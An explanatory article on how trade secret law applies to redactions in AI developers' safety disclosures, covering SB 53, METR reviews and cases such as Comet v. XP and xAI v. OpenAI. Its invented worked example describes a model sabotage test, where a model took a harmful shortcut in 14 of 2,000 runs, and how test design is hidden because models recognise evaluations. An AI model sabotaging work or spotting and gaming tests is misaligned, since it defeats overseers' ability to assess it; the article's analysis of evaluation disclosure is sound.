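# Trade secret claims in disclosures about AI models and how they are tested

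## What a trade secret is and where AI developers claim one

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about them, including rules for handling dangerous capabilities, assessments of the risks that current models pose, results of safety tests, and summaries of training data. Before publication, they often redact, or remove, passages that they say would expose a trade secret, reveal something useful to competitors, or help someone misuse the model. They keep the full version or share it privately.

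A reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph is justified, since most of the evidence is in the missing text. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that outsiders cannot always easily tell whether secret information meets the conditions for legal protection. WIPO is discussing licensing deals, where an outsider can at least sign a confidentiality agreement and see the information, an option that readers of a safety report usually lack.

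### The legal test

Information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has economic value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Three legal definitions matter most to the large AI developers. The US federal definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), governs lawsuits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. California, where several of the developers have their headquarters, defines the term in the California Civil Code's *Section 3426.1* (2023), part of the state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Article 2 of the Trade Secrets Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), contains the European Union's definition. None of the three restricts the subject matter much. The federal definition, for example, includes formulas, prototypes, methods, procedures and code. Whether information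 qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on the three requirements.

Whether information counts as secret depends mainly on what competitors know. The federal definition used to cover information not generally known to "the public", but in 2016 Congress replaced those words with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. The directive refers to the circles that normally deal with that kind of information, and California's text mentions both the public and people who could profit. A training trick that every large developer already uses would fail the federal test even if nobody outside the industry had heard of it. Readers of redacted documents mostly do not know what the developers know, so it is hard for them to judge whether a redacted detail is secret.

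Secrecy does not have to be absolute. WIPO's *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* explains that two companies can each hold the same secret if each worked it out independently and guards it. A company can also share information with a partner under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. So a developer that shows its unredacted report to an outside evaluator under such an agreement keeps any trade secrets in the report.

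The federal definition of a trade secret, unlike California's, excludes information that others could readily ascertain "through proper means". The federal statute treats reverse engineering and independent derivation as lawful, so if a rival can easily work out a model's rough size from its speed and price, that size is probably not a federal trade secret. Under California law too, reverse engineering alone is not improper.

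The second element, value, has to come from the secrecy itself. According to WIPO, the value must lie in the advantage of having something that rivals lack, so a dataset does not meet the test just by being clean and complete. The cost of the research does not matter either. Potential value is enough, so early results can qualify before anyone knows whether they lead anywhere. The European Union directive is fairly generous on this element. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, treats information as commercially valuable where its unlawful disclosure would likely harm the holder's technical potential, business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. It excludes trivial information.

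The third element is reasonable protection. WIPO's guide mentions need-to-know access, firewalls, staff training and confidentiality clauses as measures that often suffice. It also lists factors that affect how much a holder must do, including the size of the company, the value of the information, how long that value will last, and the cost of precautions compared with the risk of theft. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would have trouble arguing that careless handling of its most valuable material was reasonable.

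Facts that an employee has memorised at work can also be trade secrets if they meet the definition, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California. The directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of a job. A researcher who changes employers can take along a general sense of how to train models, but probably not the exact settings of the last training run.

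Legislators wrote these definitions for lawsuits over misappropriation, meaning theft, espionage and broken promises of confidence. The holder gets no exclusive right, so a competitor who independently discovers the same thing may use it. The definitions also don't determine what a government can require a company to publish. The directive expressly leaves in place European and national rules that require disclosure of information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities. When a transparency law lets companies redact "trade secrets", it uses a test written for disputes between businesses to decide what the public may read.

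### An assertion until a tribunal rules

An inventor applies for a patent at a patent office, which generally publishes the application after eighteen months. An examiner decides whether the invention qualifies, and protection usually lasts up to twenty years. A trade secret requires no application, and the information is protected for as long as it meets the three conditions. WIPO adds that the law does not presume a trade secret to be valid, so a holder who sues must prove every element.

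Before such a lawsuit, the information's status rests on its holder's word, and the holder may be sincerely mistaken. WIPO recommends that businesses study the criteria partly to avoid spending money on protecting information that was never a trade secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, observed that courts are often the first to confirm trade secret status, and that until they do, companies have reason to treat anything that might be a trade secret as one. He added that a company may have other, less valid reasons for wanting a passage removed.

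Trade secret protection ends when the information becomes generally known, whether through a leak, a competitor's paper or the ordinary spread of techniques through the industry. A redaction that was justified at publication can easily remain in place after that, and readers can't tell from the redacted text whether the information is still secret.

### What can qualify inside an AI company

The clearest case is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn inputs into outputs. Whoever has the weights more or less has the model. Some developers publish their weights, which are then no longer secret. Hattingh also lists architecture, training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), computing power, scientific breakthroughs, research ideas, business strategies, and new applications of methods known from other industries. Procedures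 for testing a model can also be trade secrets, since the federal definition explicitly includes methods and procedures.

Claims that training data is a trade secret deserve some caution. A developer's data mixture, meaning the proportions of sources such as code, web text and books, could well be valuable and closely held. When xAI challenged a California law on training-data disclosure, a federal court accepted in March 2026 that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But the court found xAI's pleading too general and abstract to support a ruling in the company's favour at that stage (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). Whoever claims a trade secret has to point to particular facts and show that they meet the test, whatever category of information is involved.

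Knowledge of failed experiments can also qualify as a trade secret. WIPO calls this negative information. A competitor who learns what did not work saves the time and money of trying it, and the saving could be considerable in AI research, where a single large training run is expensive.

The broadest item on Hattingh's list is the mere fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a certain capability. That fact may meet the definition of a trade secret if the company treats it as secret and rivals would gain by knowing it. This claim conflicts most directly with safety reporting, because a risk assessment that doesn't say what the model can do omits most of what it is supposed to cover.

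### Trade secrecy, commercial sensitivity and security

Developers have other reasons for withholding text, and their documents often run these together with trade secrecy.

Commercially sensitive information is anything a company prefers to keep from competitors, whether or not it meets the legal test for a trade secret. For example, a company may not want rivals to know that a model missed an internal target, even if they could make little use of the fact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, groups both kinds of information under intellectual property protection, which covers technical details, trade secrets and "other confidential business information". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the full and public versions of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic had labelled four of its five redactions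 as intellectual property. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

Security and public safety are separate from trade secrecy as reasons to withhold information. Publishing a passage on how to get round a model's safeguards could do harm even if the passage has no value to a competitor or repeats what specialists already know. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as distinct grounds for redaction. Testing a trade secret claim requires knowing what rivals know and how the company guards the information, while testing a security claim requires knowing what an attacker could do with the passage. Some material, especially model weights, qualifies on both grounds.

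Developers make many redactions without invoking the legal test for a trade secret. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said that it had removed text that would raise the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It used nearly the same wording in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. This standard, which the company chose itself, is looser than trade secret law because the information need not meet the three elements of a trade secret. It is also stricter in one respect, because the company undertakes to weigh the public benefit, which the legal definition does not require. Under this standard, Anthropic should publish even a genuine trade secret if the benefit is large enough, though the company does the weighing itself.

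A contract can also give a developer grounds to redact. The agreement behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and the company said it made its cuts because the material could accelerate other developers. That reason resembles the value element of a trade secret claim, but the contract didn't require anyone to establish the other two elements. Developers also hold information that belongs to suppliers and licensors. Andrea Martinez points out in the *American University Business Law Review* that SB 53 permits redactions for the developer's own trade secrets. A developer that has promised confidentiality to a third party would have to argue that some other law requires the redaction, and it may breach the agreement if it redacts too little.

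### The documents, and the ways text goes missing

Two of the main types of document come from SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Other documents come from company policy, training-data laws, or agreements with outside evaluators.

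| Document | What it contains | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer's rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights | SB 53, for the larger developers |
| Transparency report, often part of a "system card" | Basic facts about a new model and, from the larger developers, summaries of its risk assessments and their results | SB 53, at each release |
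| Risk report | The developer's own assessment of the dangers of its current models, with the evidence and reasoning | Company policy; Anthropic commits to one every three to six months |
| Training-data summary | A description of the data used to build a model | California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act |
| Outside review | An evaluator's judgement of the developer's evidence, often after reading a private version | Agreement between developer and evaluator |

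The larger developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The public does not see these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

The most visible way to withhold information is to mark a redaction, which lets readers see that something is missing and roughly how much. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". Under its policy, Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction in the public version of a risk report and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very high-level.

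An evaluator may paraphrase the evidence it saw, describing what kind it was and how much the evaluator relied on it, without giving the figures. The quality of these paraphrases varies, and METR noted that some redactions are hard even to describe clearly without revealing what the company wanted removed.

Readers can't always tell when information has been left out of a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that a number of details supporting its key claims had been removed without any note in the text. Information can also be left out of a document from the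 start. While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR learned in private correspondence that an automated scan Anthropic used to check for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4 percent of those tasks. Anthropic had followed up with a basic human check, which reassured METR considerably.

Counting redactions is a poor way to measure how much a company has withheld, because a high-level summary can leave out the sensitive detail and may then need no redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public test suites, monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarised their results. Such summaries can still be quite informative. On its policy web page, Anthropic (2026) describes planned security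 controls that include fake model weights as bait for intruders, and says that it balanced transparency against the need to protect its defences. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of datasets.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's risk report contains the following invented paragraph, and the public version blacks out all of it as a trade secret.

> We tested whether the model would sabotage research code. We copied real engineering tasks from our own logs and changed one detail in each to make a harmful shortcut available. Models tend to recognise the test when the changed detail appears early, so we insert it after the fortieth step. Two earlier designs, which used tasks written from scratch, failed because the models recognised them as tests. The full test takes a ninth of the computing time of our previous one. The model took the harmful shortcut in 14 of 2,000 runs.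 Staff read each of those runs.

If the developer restricts the full text to people who need it, all of them have signed confidentiality agreements, and nobody has spoken about the test in public, then the whole paragraph meets the requirement of reasonable protection. Which parts of it qualify as trade secrets then depends on the other two elements.

The opening sentence almost certainly doesn't qualify as a trade secret. Developers have published a lot about sabotage tests, so rivals learn nothing from hearing that one more company runs them. The remark about reading runs by hand fails for the same reason if that is ordinary practice, which seems likely.

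The fortieth step has the strongest claim to be a trade secret, because a competitor would otherwise have to find it by trial and error and could use it the same day once it was published. The two abandoned designs probably qualify too, as negative information. The developer might also have a safety reason to hide the fortieth step, because later models may train on the published report and learn to spot the test. That reason would apply even if the step had no value to a competitor.

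Whether copying tasks from logs is a trade secret is harder to judge. The idea is simple enough that anyone who reads it can imitate it. Hattingh describes a similar case, a novel and efficient test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise, and concludes that a company could redact the entire procedure and still comply fully with a disclosure law. If the idea is new, the sentence describing it probably qualifies as a trade secret, and the public loses the main explanation of how the test worked. If another laboratory has already published something similar, the sentence does not qualify. A specialist might know whether the idea is new, but most readers would not. The claim for the saving in computing time is weaker, since rivals would learn that a test that uses less computing time exists but not how to build one.

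The remaining item is the result, 14 in 2,000, which is the part of the paragraph that the public has most reason to want. The figure is secret and well guarded, so the claim depends on its value, and a competitor cannot build anything with it. The developer could reply that rivals would quote the figure to customers. That reply has some support under the directive's recital, which counts harm to business or financial interests, but it seems weak under the American definitions, which look to the economic value that someone else could obtain from the information. A court might disagree, but the figure probably does not qualify as a trade secret.

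The developer can also argue that the paragraph is secret as a whole even if parts of it are familiar. The law does protect combinations, and WIPO gives the example of a secret process for making a particular mixture of known chemicals. But the combination itself has to confer the advantage, and reporting a test result alongside a method does not make the result part of the method. A narrower redaction would remove the fortieth step, the failed designs and perhaps the use of logs. The reader would learn that the model misbehaved in 0.7 percent of runs, but would still have little idea how realistic the test was.

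### Who should decide

People take four main positions on who should make judgements like these. Some would leave them to the developers, because they know best what their rivals know and how much a disclosure would harm their business. Others treat trade secrets as property, so that a law forcing their publication may be a taking, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Supporters of public review want an authority to read the full text, demand evidence for each claim and order publication where the evidence is too weak. Supporters of confidential access would let outside evaluators, but not the public, read the full text and report whether the missing parts change the conclusions.

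## How courts test a trade secret claim

Most of the law on judging secrecy claims comes from lawsuits in which one company accuses another of taking its information. In the United States, the accuser can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, state law, or both. It has to prove that the information meets every element of a trade secret and that the defendant improperly acquired, used or disclosed it.

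### Naming the secret

The claimant has to say what the secret is. Section 2019.210 of the California Code of Civil Procedure requires a company suing under the state's trade secret act to identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before it begins discovery about the secret. In discovery, each side hands over documents and answers questions under oath. Without this rule, a company could search its rival's files and then define its secret to match what it found. An early definition also lets the defendant check whether it already knew the information or someone had published it. The company does not have to make the secret public at this point, because the judge can order everyone who receives the description to keep it confidential.

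Federal law also requires a precise description, but sets no deadline for it. The main authority in California's federal courts is *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, a dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies. Quintara claimed eleven trade secrets and sued only under the federal act. The trial judge ordered it to describe them in detail before discovery, then struck nine from the case because their descriptions were too vague. Quintara dropped one of the remaining two, and a jury ruled against it on the other.

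In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the judge should not have struck the nine claimed secrets. *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (Demers, Nemec and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's rule does not control a purely federal claim. A federal claimant must still distinguish its secret from general knowledge in the trade, but whether it has done so is a question of fact. Courts should normally decide that question at trial or at summary judgment, where a judge rules without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

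Federal judges can still press claimants early on to specify their trade secrets. According to Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025), a judge may first restrict discovery to whether the claimant has identified its secrets. A judge may also exclude details that the claimant should have supplied sooner. Patently-O's *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA* (2025) criticised the Ninth Circuit's ruling for leaving juries to decide whether a secret has been described specifically enough, which makes these cases harder to manage. The criticism seems fair because a vague claim can now last longer and cost the defendant more before anyone rules on it.

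AI companies may find it unusually hard to define their trade secrets precisely, because they do not fully understand how their own models work. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, quotes Professor John Villasenor as saying that a claimant cannot admit that it does not know how its algorithm works and then claim whatever the algorithm is doing as its secret.

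Under either the California or the federal rule, a developer defending a blacked-out appendix would have to divide it into items and justify each one, at least to the judge and the other side.

### Proving that it was secret

The Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) shows how much proof a claim can need even when the theft is fairly obvious. Both companies make components used to make computer chips. In February 2018 three senior engineers left Comet for XP, taking thousands of confidential files. Within nine days they had delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new products. While still at Comet, one of them had offered XP's headhunter a "turnkey" design in a call that the headhunter recorded.

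Comet originally claimed twenty trade secrets but took only five to trial, at the judge's urging. Claimants often drop items to keep a case simple, so this is little evidence about the merits of the other fifteen. The judge ruled for XP on one claim, which covered manufacturing, sales and pricing. The jury found that XP had not misappropriated another, apparently because the information was already available outside Comet. Comet won on the remaining three and received $40 million, half of it in punitive damages, and an injunction against further use.

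The Ninth Circuit threw out that judgment in July 2026 because the trial judge had put the burden of proof on the wrong party. He had told the jury that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable, meaning that others could have obtained it lawfully without much difficulty or expense. California law puts that burden on the defendant, who must also have actually obtained the information lawfully. Under the federal act, the claimant must prove that the information was *not* readily ascertainable. Comet had dropped its California claims during the trial, but the judge kept the California instruction over XP's objection.

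XP's misconduct could not make up for the missing proof. The Ninth Circuit explained that the test is what another expert in the field could have learned by proper means, regardless of what the defendant did. To defend a redaction under this standard, a developer would need to show that a competent rival could not easily work out the detail from the developer's products, papers and patents. Evidence that the developer guards the detail closely would not be enough.

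Courts rely on expert witnesses to test trade secret claims. XP's expert testified that anyone could measure the parts in products already on the market, and that other companies' patents and product bulletins disclosed significant aspects of the designs. Comet's expert replied that Comet's private performance data was the key to choosing the right components. Comet added that taking a product apart would not reveal its material properties or manufacturing variation. Two of the three appeals judges thought a properly instructed jury had to choose between these accounts, and noted that they lacked most of the exhibits the experts had used in their explanations. The third judge dissented because he thought the undisputed evidence made the same verdict likely under a correct instruction.

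Comet also hurt its case by bundling its information together. Each of its claimed secrets was a large collection of files, and its damages expert assumed that all the confidential information in them was valuable to XP. Because some of the contents might be readily ascertainable, the court could not tell how much of the award was for the rest. A developer bundles information in much the same way when it removes a whole section of a report because parts of it are secret.

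A claimant under federal law can therefore wait longer to define its secret than one under California law, but has more to prove. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* suggests that *Quintara* may have made purely federal claims more attractive, and that *Comet* may change that.

After proving secrecy, the claimant has to prove misappropriation, and stolen AI research can be hard to trace. If a customer list goes missing and a rival starts calling the customers, a court can easily infer theft. Beck Reed Riden point out that nobody outside a developer can see whether a stolen file influenced a model, and that even the developer might struggle to tell. Courts can sometimes infer misappropriation from circumstances. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking source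 code to a competitor. Its expert said that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities that the competitor demonstrated only ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position as WeRide, where WeRide's code would work. The judge found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant before trial. The same inference would be weaker against a large AI developer, since such companies regularly release new capabilities without stealing anything.

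This process takes years. Comet sued in 2020, won its verdict in 2022, and now faces a new trial on three secrets unless the Supreme Court intervenes. The appeals court set aside both the damages and the more than $17 million in attorney fees that the trial court had awarded Comet. Most trade secret cases are smaller, but even one that ends before discovery can cost a defendant over $1 million, as xAI's suit against OpenAI did.

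### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and nearly all went to OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI that September in federal court in San Francisco. It alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another had copied confidential files to his own device. Both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted messaging app. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says it never acquired any xAI secrets.

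OpenAI asked the judge, Rita Lin, to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. In February 2026 Lin decided that they did not. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reported that she found no allegations about OpenAI's own conduct. xAI had not alleged facts indicating that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Lin wrote that possessing a trade secret is not enough for misappropriation. She thought xAI might have a valid claim against a couple of the employees, but it had sued only OpenAI.

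xAI had earlier weakened its own position by obtaining a temporary restraining order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. According to Beck Reed Riden, this probably protected the code, but it also left no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything Li took.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused because xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, that Li understood these stages, and that OpenAI wanted the secrets of xAI's Grok 4 model.

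In June, Lin dismissed this version too and barred xAI from filing another. xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Lin's concern that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

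xAI filed notice of appeal on July 13, 2026. On the same day OpenAI asked Lin to order xAI to pay its legal expenses. Losing a case is not enough for such an order, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* explains, because the federal act requires a finding that the claimant sued in bad faith. OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage employees from joining a rival. Both the appeal and the fee request appear to be undecided as of December 2026.

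The case shows that courts demand specific facts about what a defendant did, but it is poor evidence about whether AI companies exaggerate their secrets. Lin's reasons for dismissing it concerned OpenAI's conduct, so she did not need to decide whether Grok's source code or training methods were trade secrets. No expert testified about what rivals already knew. By contrast, in xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, the court objected that the company had described its secrets too abstractly.

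A newer case, which Apple filed against OpenAI on July 10, 2026, may get further. Apple alleges that OpenAI stole hardware secrets to build consumer devices, and that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple executive, told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. If Apple can support the allegation about the interviews, it will have the evidence of the employer's own conduct that Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues, among other things, that Apple has not shown that it owns "a protectable trade secret".

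OpenAI may soon make secrecy claims of its own in the same case. In October it alleged that a former employee had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that the company asked for time to investigate possible counterclaims. If OpenAI brings them, it will have to identify its secrets and prove them like any other claimant.

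### Sealing and Kadrey v. Meta

A company can also ask a court to protect information without suing anyone for taking it. American court files are public by default, so a party that wants to keep part of a filing secret has to ask the judge to seal it. The judge reads both the full text and the party's reasons for secrecy, so a sealing request is the closest thing in ordinary litigation to a review of a redaction.

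When a party wants to keep a filed document secret, federal courts in California apply one of two standards, depending on why the document was filed. If it accompanies a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case, the party must give "compelling reasons" for secrecy, supported by specific facts, and the judge weighs them against the public's interest in understanding the case. For other documents, such as those attached to a routine discovery dispute, the party needs only "good cause." This lower standard still requires the party to show a particular harm, and a general statement that the material is sensitive is not enough.

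Trade secrets can be a compelling reason to seal a passage in a court filing, and so can other business information that would damage a company's competitive position if disclosed. A judge can therefore seal a passage without deciding whether it is a trade secret. Neither embarrassment nor the risk of further lawsuits is enough by itself. Northern California's federal court also requires narrow requests, so a company normally has to mark the passages it wants sealed and file a public version of the rest.

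Meta failed to meet these requirements in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case in which a group of authors sued over the use of their books to train its Llama models. The authors asked to add new claims, citing internal Meta messages about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. Meta asked to seal large parts of the papers. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused, calling the sealing request "preposterous". He wrote that Meta's purpose was to "avoid negative publicity" and that the request was clearly not designed to protect information that competitors could use.

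Chhabria thought so because one passage Meta wanted to hide was an employee's warning that press coverage of Meta's use of a dataset it knew was pirated might weaken its position in negotiations with regulators. That sentence would not have helped a competitor build a better model. The judge also warned Meta that he would unseal everything if it made another unreasonably broad request.

The order shows that Meta, a large AI developer advised by experienced lawyers, asked a court to treat embarrassing text as confidential business information. The motive became apparent only because someone outside the company could read the passages. If Meta had cut the same sentences from a report on its website, readers could not have seen them. The order concerns one company and one set of filings, so it does not establish how common such requests are.

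### Examining a secret without publishing it

Judges can test a secrecy claim without destroying the secret. The simplest way is for the judge to read the material alone, which lawyers call *in camera* review. This works well for questions like the one in *Kadrey*, where a judge needs no technical training to see that a remark about regulators does not explain how to build a model. It works less well when the judge has to decide whether the industry already uses a certain training method, because nobody is there to contradict the company's explanation.

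Courts usually let the other side examine technical material under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. The strictest orders give access only to the opposing company's outside lawyers and approved experts, not its own staff. The company that owns the information gets the experts' names in advance and can object, for example because one of them also works for a competitor. The court can punish anyone who breaks the order.

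Source code often gets extra protection. Under the model order that Northern California's federal court publishes for such cases, the owner loads the code onto a secured computer with no internet connection, in a locked room. Experts can read and search it there, take notes, and request paper copies of limited portions, but they may not copy the code to their own devices. Developers could use roughly the same arrangement for model weights or test procedures, although experts might need to run a model as well as read files.

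*State v. Pickett*, a 2021 New Jersey appeals court decision, shows why the terms of such an inspection matter. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett over a fatal shooting, and their DNA evidence depended on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely a person is to have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Pickett's lawyers wanted independent experts to examine its source code. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, said the code was a trade secret and that other scientists had already validated the program without reading the code.

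Cybergenetics offered an inspection, but on terms the defence considered unworkable. The defence's experts could look at the code under supervision and take only handwritten notes, and they would face a $1 million penalty if they mishandled it. The company's founder estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the roughly 170,000 lines of code. This suggests that allowing only handwritten notes was also a serious obstacle.

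The appeals court ordered TrueAllele's code disclosed to the defendant's experts under a protective order whose terms the trial judge would set. It told judges facing such requests to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; and whether safeguards can protect the company's property. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable, and it accepted that the code might be both valuable and secret. It held that the defendant could examine the code anyway because the state was using the results against him.

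The *New York Times* obtained a similar inspection of AI training data in its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. OpenAI does not publish its training data, and the newspaper needed to find out which of its articles the data contained. In late 2024 OpenAI provided two virtual machines, computers simulated in software, on which lawyers and experts for the *Times* and other newspapers could search the data. They told the court they had spent more than 150 hours searching in the first weeks of November.

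Then OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. The experts could no longer use it to show where OpenAI had copied the newspapers' articles, and they had to redo much of the work. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional, while OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. Whatever the cause, an inspector who has to work on the owner's equipment depends on the owner's competence and cooperation.

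These methods show that a secret can be checked without being given away, but the information mostly stays with the parties. The *Times*'s experts may know a great deal about OpenAI's data, but the protective order forbids them to tell anyone else. The public learns something only if a party puts the material in a court filing or presents it at trial, and even then the owner can ask the judge to seal it.

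### Who can bring a redaction to court

Secrecy became an issue in these cases because someone with another reason to be in court needed the information. None of the cases began because a company had left something out of a published document. Comet and xAI sued rivals that had hired their staff, the authors and the *Times* sued over copyright, and Pickett was defending himself against a murder charge.

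A person who reads a redacted risk report usually has no grounds to sue over the redactions. Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and California's general law against unfair business practices requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Someone who downloads a free report and finds a paragraph missing would have trouble showing either. The reader also has no contract with the developer that promises the full text.

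A company that asserts a trade secret in a misappropriation case wants a remedy, such as damages or an injunction, and has to prove its claim to get it. A developer that redacts a passage already has what it wants, so it has no reason to sue. Anyone challenging the redaction has to start the case without having seen the passage, and probably can't say what is in it.

The strongest legal argument for readers is that a lack of information can itself be an injury. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the US Supreme Court let a group of voters sue because they could not obtain information about political donations that they believed the law required an organisation to publish. California's SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to publish certain facts. But Congress had expressly given people in the voters' position a right to sue, and SB 53 gives readers no such right. Only California's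 Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties.

Journalists and other members of the public can ask a judge to unseal documents in somebody else's case without showing any injury beyond the loss of access, and they sometimes succeed. This right covers only court records, so it applies to a developer's full risk report only if a party has filed the report in court. That could happen if a person harmed by a model sued the developer and argued that it had predicted the harm in its internal assessments, or if investors claimed that the public version had misled them. The claimant would have to get past a motion to dismiss, obtain the report in discovery, probably under a protective order, and file it with the court. A judge might still seal the relevant pages. Only a few redacted passages are likely to become public this way, and mostly years after the model has gone out of use.

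Criminal defendants have a stronger claim to see secret material, as *Pickett* shows, but only when it bears on the evidence against them. That could well include the error rates of an AI system that identified a suspect, but would rarely include a developer's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon. People can use public-records requests to get some documents that a government holds, but not the risk summaries that developers send to California under SB 53.

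A leak could test the claim more directly. If an employee published the missing pages and the developer sued for misappropriation, the developer would have to identify the secrets in them and prove each one, and a court might find that some of the text was never a trade secret. But the developer could instead sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, where it might not have to prove a trade secret. The employee would risk a job and a great deal of money. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This is much safer for the employee, but the public doesn't see the pages and no court rules on whether they were secret.

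The Attorney General is the exception that best fits redacted safety reports. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted text for five years, so the state could demand the original and argue in court that the law did not permit a redaction. The developer would then have to defend specific redactions before a judge who could read the hidden text. But the Attorney General has to decide that a redaction is worth a lawsuit, probably before seeing that text. A reader who suspects a developer of redacting too much can complain to the office but cannot make it sue.

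## The case for letting developers judge their own redactions

Few redactions reach a court, so whoever makes one usually decides whether it stands. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that leaves this decision with the developer. Supporters think this is the right approach even if companies are self-interested. In their view, publishing a real secret by mistake does more lasting damage than hiding a sentence that could have been public, and the company knows best which sentences contain real secrets.

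### What supporters argue

A company can publish withheld text later, but it can't take back a trade secret it has published. When xAI sued over California's training-data law in December 2025, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Safety documents raise the same problem, since rivals can read them for free on the day they appear. Later publication doesn't fully make up for the delay to readers, though, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

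The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted developers to have more freedom than California gave them in SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, quotes a joint letter in which the three trade groups objected to making developers justify redactions. They thought it would work better not to require disclosure of any confidential or proprietary information. One reason to dislike justifications is that they can reveal part of what the redaction protects, as METR noticed with some redactions.

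The trade bodies also saw the state as a possible source of leaks. They warned in their letter that, without "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries, the risk summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services could make people less safe. The same concern applies to showing officials the full text in confidence, which is the obvious answer to the fear of competitors.

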